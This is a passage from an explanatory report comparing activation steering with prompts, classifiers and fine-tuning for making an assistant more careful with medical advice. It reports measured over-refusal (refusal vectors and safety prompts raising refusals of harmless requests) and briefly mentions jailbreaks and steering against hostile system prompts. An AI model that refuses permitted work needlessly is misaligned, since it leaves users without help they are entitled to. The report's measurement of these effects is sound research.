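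Imitating the shift more than halved refusals in both models but made risky replies more common. Removing the direction altogether raised risk further and made the models less likely to mention suicide or self-harm. On Llama, the share of replies mentioning either fell from 73.7% to 52.6%. With guidance, Phi's replies stayed almost as safe when the team cancelled the shift, even though refusals rose, so the protocol must have improved the replies mainly through something other than the shift.

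Shifts of the same size in random directions help show how specific the effect was. On Phi, a random shift left refusals almost unchanged, at 32.8%. On Llama, Goel and colleagues describe the effects of random and real shifts as comparable, which is true only of explicit refusals. These fell from 18.6% to 7.7% with the random shift and to 6.2% with the real one, while total refusals were 31.7% with the random shift and 14.9% with the real one. Cancelling the shift did not bring refusals back on Llama, so the refusal direction explains less of the effect of guidance there than on Phi.

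Steering strongly towards refusal gave worse results. The researchers added 0.75 times the full refusal vector while the models replied to 200 Reddit posts with guidance in the prompt. Phi's refusals rose from 1% to 94.5%, its risky replies rose from 3% to 39%, and 62.5% of its output degenerated into repetition or symbols. Llama's text did not degenerate, but its refusals rose from 0% to 23% and its risky replies from 4% to 13%.

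The team also measured the effect on harmless instructions unrelated to suicide. With 0.5 times the vector, Phi refused 72% of them, up from 2%, and 45% of its output degenerated. Llama refused 10%, up from 1%, and its text was no worse. A random vector of the same length made Phi refuse only 4%, though 13% of its output degenerated. This is direct evidence that a refusal vector can affect responses to unrelated requests, but the team did not test knowledge or mathematics.

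The fall in risky replies under guidance probably overstates the benefit somewhat, because most of the risk without guidance came from inattention, including missed signs of suicide risk, and the protocol specifically tells the model to address that. The researchers also did not measure how people in distress responded. Even so, refusal and risk moved in opposite directions on the same posts, which is a strong argument against using refusal as a proxy for careful care.

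### Flagging urgent cases

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to the company's aim, reported in *Interpretability without actionability*. They asked Qwen 2.5 7B, a general assistant, to decide whether patient messages and notes described a hazard that needed action. Of the 400 cases, 144 described hazards, including drug interactions, overdoses and obstetric emergencies. Without steering, the model flagged 65 hazards and missed 79.

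The researchers computed the difference between the model's mean activations for hazards it flagged and for those it missed, scaled it to length 1, and added it at layer 23. At strength 1, steering corrected five missed hazards but lost five correct detections, which was no better than steering with a random direction. At strength 10, it corrected 19 of the 79 misses and lost 4 of the 65 correct detections.

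That net gain of 15 is unlikely to be due to chance (McNemar's test, z = 15/√23, or about 3.1). But the researchers tested the vector on the same hazards they had used to compute it, so the gain on new cases could be smaller. They also ran out of computing time before testing a random direction at strength 10. At strength 5, the vector produced a net gain of 10 cases, while a random direction produced a net loss of 6.

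Some of the vector's success may also have come from changing how the model worded advice it was already giving. The scoring software looked for phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed equivalent advice in the third person, such as to contact the patient's healthcare provider. With a better list of phrases, the unsteered model's detections rose from 65 to 105, so about 40 of the 79 hazards counted as missed were probably detected. Basu and colleagues argue that this scoring flaw does not bias their estimates because it applies equally with and without steering. However, they also used the software's labels to build the vector, so the vector could partly reflect differences in wording.

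The most important missing figure is the false-alarm rate under steering. A false alarm could send a patient with a mild cold to hospital needlessly. The unsteered model raised an alarm on 40 of the 256 harmless cases, or 16%. At strength 10, steering raised the share of hazards detected from 45% to 56%. If false alarms also rose, to about 23%, d′ would stay at 0.9, and steering would have made the model more likely to raise an alarm but no better at recognising danger.

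A linear probe on the model's activations separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982, but the model's replies flagged only 45% of the hazards. The researchers emphasise this difference, which they describe as a 53-point gap between knowledge and action. The two figures measure different things, though, so subtracting one from the other means little.

The probe may also have been able to separate the cases by writing style, without recognising danger. Doctors wrote 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases came from real patient messages. A classifier that detected only who had written the text would reach an AUROC of about 0.83. The model may still represent danger well, but the experiment does not separate danger from writing style.

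Clamping sparse-autoencoder features changed no outputs, whether the team raised 20 hazard-associated features to their average level in detected cases or to twice that level. They suggest that later layers compensated, but complete compensation would be surprising because their method also replaced each activation with the autoencoder's imperfect copy, which would normally alter at least a few words. The intervention may not have taken effect, so this result is weak evidence against clamping.

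Basu and colleagues report no test of general ability, so their experiment doesn't show whether the vector damaged Qwen's performance in mathematics.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have steered a general assistant towards more careful medical advice and also tested its general abilities. Lee's team made models refuse health questions, and Soligo's team trained a narrow vector for bad medical advice, but neither produced a more careful answer. Other medical work has different aims. *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors* (2026) steers models that write reports from medical images, to reduce clinical errors. *Navigating through the hidden embedding space* (2025) uses contrastive activation addition to reduce bias in mental-health assessments.

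The gap exists even though there are ways to measure caution. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) reports a test of four general assistants, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on clinical cases, some of which lacked information needed for a safe answer. Adding an instruction about whether the evidence was sufficient cut unsafe overconfidence from 49.3% to 24.7% across 1,200 pairs of replies, as scored by a judge model. A steering study could use the same cases and scoring on an open-weight model, then run MMLU and GSM8K with the vector active.

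## Compared with prompts, classifiers and fine-tuning

The company could also make its assistant more careful without steering activations. It could write a system prompt, the instructions that the software places before every conversation: "If the user may act on a medical answer, state any serious risk and say whom to ask. Answer exam questions and write fiction as usual." It could use a classifier to pick out medical questions and send only those to a more careful prompt or model. Or it could fine-tune the model, training its weights further on examples of careful answers.

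| | System prompt | Classifier with a careful prompt | Fine-tuning | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | None, apart from test questions | Labelled prompts, or none if a language model does the sorting | Careful answers, from dozens to many thousands | Dozens of contrast pairs or more |
| Access | Any model | Any model | The weights, or a provider's fine-tuning service | The activations |
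| How to reverse it | Delete the text | Turn off the routing | Restore the old weights or remove the adapter | Set the strength to 0 |
| Cost per reply | About 100 extra prompt tokens | One run of the classifier | Little or none | Almost none, unless a gate adds more |

A prompt adds a small amount of computation. The prompts that GPT-4o-mini wrote to steer other models in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) averaged 93 tokens. Processing them takes an 8-billion-parameter model about 1.5 trillion arithmetic operations, although the software can store the result and reuse it. Adding a vector at one layer of Llama 3.1 8B takes 4,096 additions per token. A gate can cancel this saving, as in the gated clinical system that nearly doubled the resources needed to run MedGemma.

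No published study appears to have compared these four methods on caution in a single domain. The measured comparisons cover other behaviours, mostly inserting a topic or refusing harmful requests.

### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The researchers tried to make the models express concepts taken from the labels of sparse-autoencoder features, using 500 concepts for each of two layers per model. Each concept had 144 training examples, half of which expressed it. For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction for each concept, and the researchers placed it before the user's request.

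A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 2 for the concept (C), relevance to the request (I) and fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

A fluent, relevant reply that only partly expresses the concept scores 3 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5), or 1.5. The overall score is zero if any of the three scores is zero. The table averages the results over each model's two layers.

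| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts per layer) | 0.68 | – |
| Low-rank adapter | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference in means | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Vector trained by gradient descent | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Prompting improved greatly with model size, while most other methods did not. LoReFT, which matched prompting on the smaller model, is hard to classify. It learns a change to the activations without changing the weights, but Wu and colleagues count it as fine-tuning. Sprocket Lab's *Activation Steering vs. Finetuning* (2025) counts this family of methods as steering and reports that it can match low-rank adapters with 15 to 65 times fewer parameters.

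The training data may have disadvantaged difference in means. GPT-4o-mini wrote the examples that expressed a concept, while Gemma wrote the others in reply to different instructions. Subtracting the two averages would therefore capture differences in writer and subject as well as the concept. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because difference in means still did poorly when Yang and colleagues later used pairs that shared an instruction and a writer.

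AxBench also differs from the company's problem in that the concept to be added can be unrelated to the question. For example, a model might have to work "terms related to online gambling and casinos" into a reply about the noble houses in *A Song of Ice and Fire*. A bleeding warning is relevant to an answer about warfarin, so it should be easier to add with either prompting or steering. The steering test did not measure knowledge, mathematics or needless refusals.

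### What later work has changed

Sparse autoencoders now look better than they did in AxBench. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) selected features by their effect on the model's output rather than by the text that activates them, and nearly tripled the scores on Gemma-2-9B. Tripling AxBench's figures for that model would still give only about 0.4 and 0.6 at the two layers, well below the 1.07 for prompting. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines.

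Methods that learn the intervention have improved too. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025), several of the AxBench researchers trained steering on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. A-PSR, from *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), learns to imitate a prompt's effect on the activations, so a company would have to write a good prompt before using it.

Yang's team found that A-PSR beats prompting on AxBench's overall score but does more harm to the rest of the reply. On Gemma-2-2B, A-PSR raised the concept score by 1.31 and lowered relevance by 0.48, while a written instruction raised the concept score by 0.96 and lowered relevance by 0.11. More broadly, the team found that no steering method beat the written instruction on both effect and side effects.

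In the same study, difference in means kept much of its effect when the researchers cut the training set to a few examples, while A-PSR, ReFT-r1 and low-rank adapters needed more data. But its vector was one of the weakest, and it transferred poorly to other languages. On Gemma-2-2B in four languages other than English, prompting kept all of its improvement in the overall score, A-PSR and low-rank adapters kept 92%, and difference in means kept 46%.

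For the medical assistant, a prompt can also include exceptions to its instructions, an advantage that these scores do not measure. The sentence about exam questions and fiction addresses the two prompts that a topic gate handles worst. Evidence from health-related text also supports prompting. When Goel's team put the clinicians' protocol in the prompt, risky replies to disclosures of suicidal thoughts became much rarer.

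Prompts have side effects too. The safety prompt in O'Brien's experiment barely affected general ability but more than doubled refusals of safe requests in XSTest. Users can also try to get a model to ignore its instructions, and Wu and colleagues list jailbreaks among the limitations of both prompting and fine-tuning.

### Steering with single neurons

Steering needs less preparation if a useful vector already exists inside the model. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested this in open-weight models as part of the Anthropic Fellows Program. Their neurons are the individual units of the feed-forward step, each of which adds a fixed vector to the residual stream in proportion to its activity:

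update = Σ aⱼ(h) dⱼ

Here aⱼ(h) is the activity of neuron j and dⱼ is its output vector. A neuron is already a steering vector with a built-in gate, because it contributes little when its activity is low. Steering with dⱼ at a constant strength bypasses that gate.

The researchers chose neurons by what makes them fire and what they contribute to the output, using either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search. They report that the chosen neurons steer behaviour about as well as trained methods. With this approach, the company might not need contrast pairs, but someone would still have to find a neuron that produces useful warnings rather than stock disclaimers. Even a neuron that matches trained steering methods may do worse than a prompt.

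Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. If the same is true of medical text, a company that already has labelled questions would do better to train a classifier for its gate.

### Classifiers that recognise medical advice

Before gated steering became common, companies were looking for ways to detect medical advice. Cheng, Gentile and colleagues argued in *Don't be my Doctor! Recognizing Healthcare Advice in Large Language Models* (2024) that most datasets for testing safeguards paid too little attention to such advice. They built HeAL, a set of examples they selected and labelled by hand, to test how well language models recognise health advice. They then used this ability to safeguard models deployed in industry.

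Medical advice is a narrower target than medicine as a whole. A classifier that learned to distinguish advice, such as "Take 400 mg with food", from medical facts, such as "CYP2C9 metabolises S-warfarin", could leave the pharmacology exam question alone, which would probably trigger a gate built on health topics. The company could also run the classifier on draft replies and send back any that contain advice to check that they include the warning.

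The classifier can be simple. In AxBench's detection test, difference in means distinguished text that expressed a concept from text that did not with an average AUROC of 0.94, and a classifier that only counted words reached 0.91. Wu and colleagues caution that word counts exploit regularities in machine-written text, so real messages from patients may be harder to classify.

Routing leaves unrelated answers unchanged, as a closed gate does, and it also works with a model whose activations the company cannot access. But the classifier makes the same kinds of mistake as a gate, including many false alarms when medical questions are rare. It only identifies medical questions, so the quality of the answers depends on the prompt or model that receives them. Gated steering is therefore worth the extra work only if the vector produces better medical answers than a careful prompt, or if the gate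 makes fewer mistakes than the classifier.

### CLEAR and fine-tuning

*CLEAR* (2026) puts a gate on a fine-tuned adapter. The backbone's weights stay frozen, and the method adds a low-rank update ΔW to some of its attention matrices:

h′ = (W + g ΔW) h

The gate is a small network that takes the prompt's activations at three layers as input and outputs a number g between 0 and 1, which stays fixed for the whole reply.

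The researchers trained the gate and adapter together on 261,559 examples from WildJailbreak, a public dataset of harmful requests and harmless ones that sometimes resemble them. The adapter learned only from safe replies to harmful requests. To separate the gate's scores, the training also penalised each pair of a harmful prompt u and a harmless prompt s by

max(0, m − (g_u − g_s))

With a margin m of 0.7, a pair scoring 0.9 and 0.1 incurs no penalty, while a pair scoring 0.6 and 0.4 incurs 0.5.

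The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The first column gives the share of harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark that the model fulfilled.

| Version | Harmful requests fulfilled | Safe XSTest prompts refused | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.3% | 2.8% | 75.1% | 66.8% |
| Full fine-tuning | 2.0% | 10.8% | 66.3% | 63.9% |
| Adapter always on | 0.0% | 6.4% | 66.7% | 64.2% |
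| CLEAR | 0.5% | 4.8% | 73.5% | 63.6% |

CLEAR was about as safe as the other two tuned versions and scored up to 7.1 points higher on GSM8K, but its MMLU score was the lowest of the four. A gate that closed fully on exam questions would have left the MMLU score unchanged, so the adapter must have been at least partly active. One reason may be that the gate's output comes from a sigmoid function, which never reaches exactly zero. Another may be that some of MMLU's questions on medicine, law and computer security look risky. The gate could also stay partly open on the pharmacology exam question.

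Results varied between models. On Qwen2.5-7B, harmful completions fell from 29% to 2% and the GSM8K score did not change. On Gemma-2-2B, CLEAR refused 9.6% of safe XSTest prompts, more than either ungated version. Tuning without a gate does not always harm mathematical performance. Llama-3-8B-RR, another safety-tuned version of the same Llama model, scored 76.4% on GSM8K and refused only 2.4% of safe prompts, but it fulfilled 15.5% of harmful requests.

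The experiment shows what a gate can add to fine-tuning, but it did not include a steering vector. The company would also have to replace the harmful prompts with medical questions and the safe replies with careful answers. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) notes that steering research has mostly compared steering methods with each other or with prompts, and rarely with fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning makes the most sense for a company that can collect many good answers. The examples can show a warning followed by a referral for the patient, a plain answer for the student and an uninterrupted story for the novelist. If the model learns the difference, the company needs neither a gate nor special software. But training may also change abilities that the examples do not cover.

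### Steering during training

Steering can also limit the damage from fine-tuning, as in preventative steering, a technique from research on persona vectors (directions for character traits). The developer adds a vector for an unwanted trait while the model trains and removes it afterwards. Suppose some training data would push a model 3 units towards malice. If the developer supplies those 3 units with a vector, the model can fit the data without its weights shifting towards malice. Once the developer removes the vector, the model's malice is back near zero.

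One of the persona-vector researchers described an informal test on medical questions with correct answers. The team added a vector for "evil" at a strength that had fully prevented that trait when the training answers contained mistakes. Training on correct answers should not make a model malicious, so the test mainly showed whether the vector itself did harm.

| Version | MMLU | Mistakes in medical answers |
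|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 72.4 | 12% |
| Fine-tuned without steering | 68.8 | 4% |
| Fine-tuned with steering | 72.3 | 4% |

Fine-tuning cut medical mistakes by two thirds in both cases, and steering prevented almost all of the loss in MMLU. It is unclear why a vector for malice would protect general knowledge. The researcher described the experiments as preliminary. The company could try a related approach that nobody appears to have tested, which is to add a refusal vector while training on careful answers, so that the model learns to give warnings without also learning to refuse.

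### Where steering has an advantage

The case for steering during use is strongest when a company runs a small open model that follows instructions poorly. In AxBench, prompting scored only 0.71 on Gemma-2-2B, and at one layer ReFT-r1 nearly matched it, scoring 0.63 to prompting's 0.70. Steering can also keep working when text in the conversation pushes the model in the opposite direction. It did so under the hostile system prompt in Herbster's experiment and against insistent users in the gated clinical system, although the strongest proprietary models resisted such users without steering.

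A company can also raise a vector's strength by a tenth and measure the result, whereas changing a prompt from "be careful" to "be very careful" may have no effect or a large one. But the usable range of strengths can be narrow. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) chose settings for contrastive activation addition under a fixed limit on lost ability. With a limit of 1%, only 37.5% of the settings held up on both behaviour and ability, compared with 72.7% at a limit of 3%. Some settings that passed the chosen benchmarks still damaged other abilities, so the company would have to test dose calculations directly even if GSM8K showed no loss.
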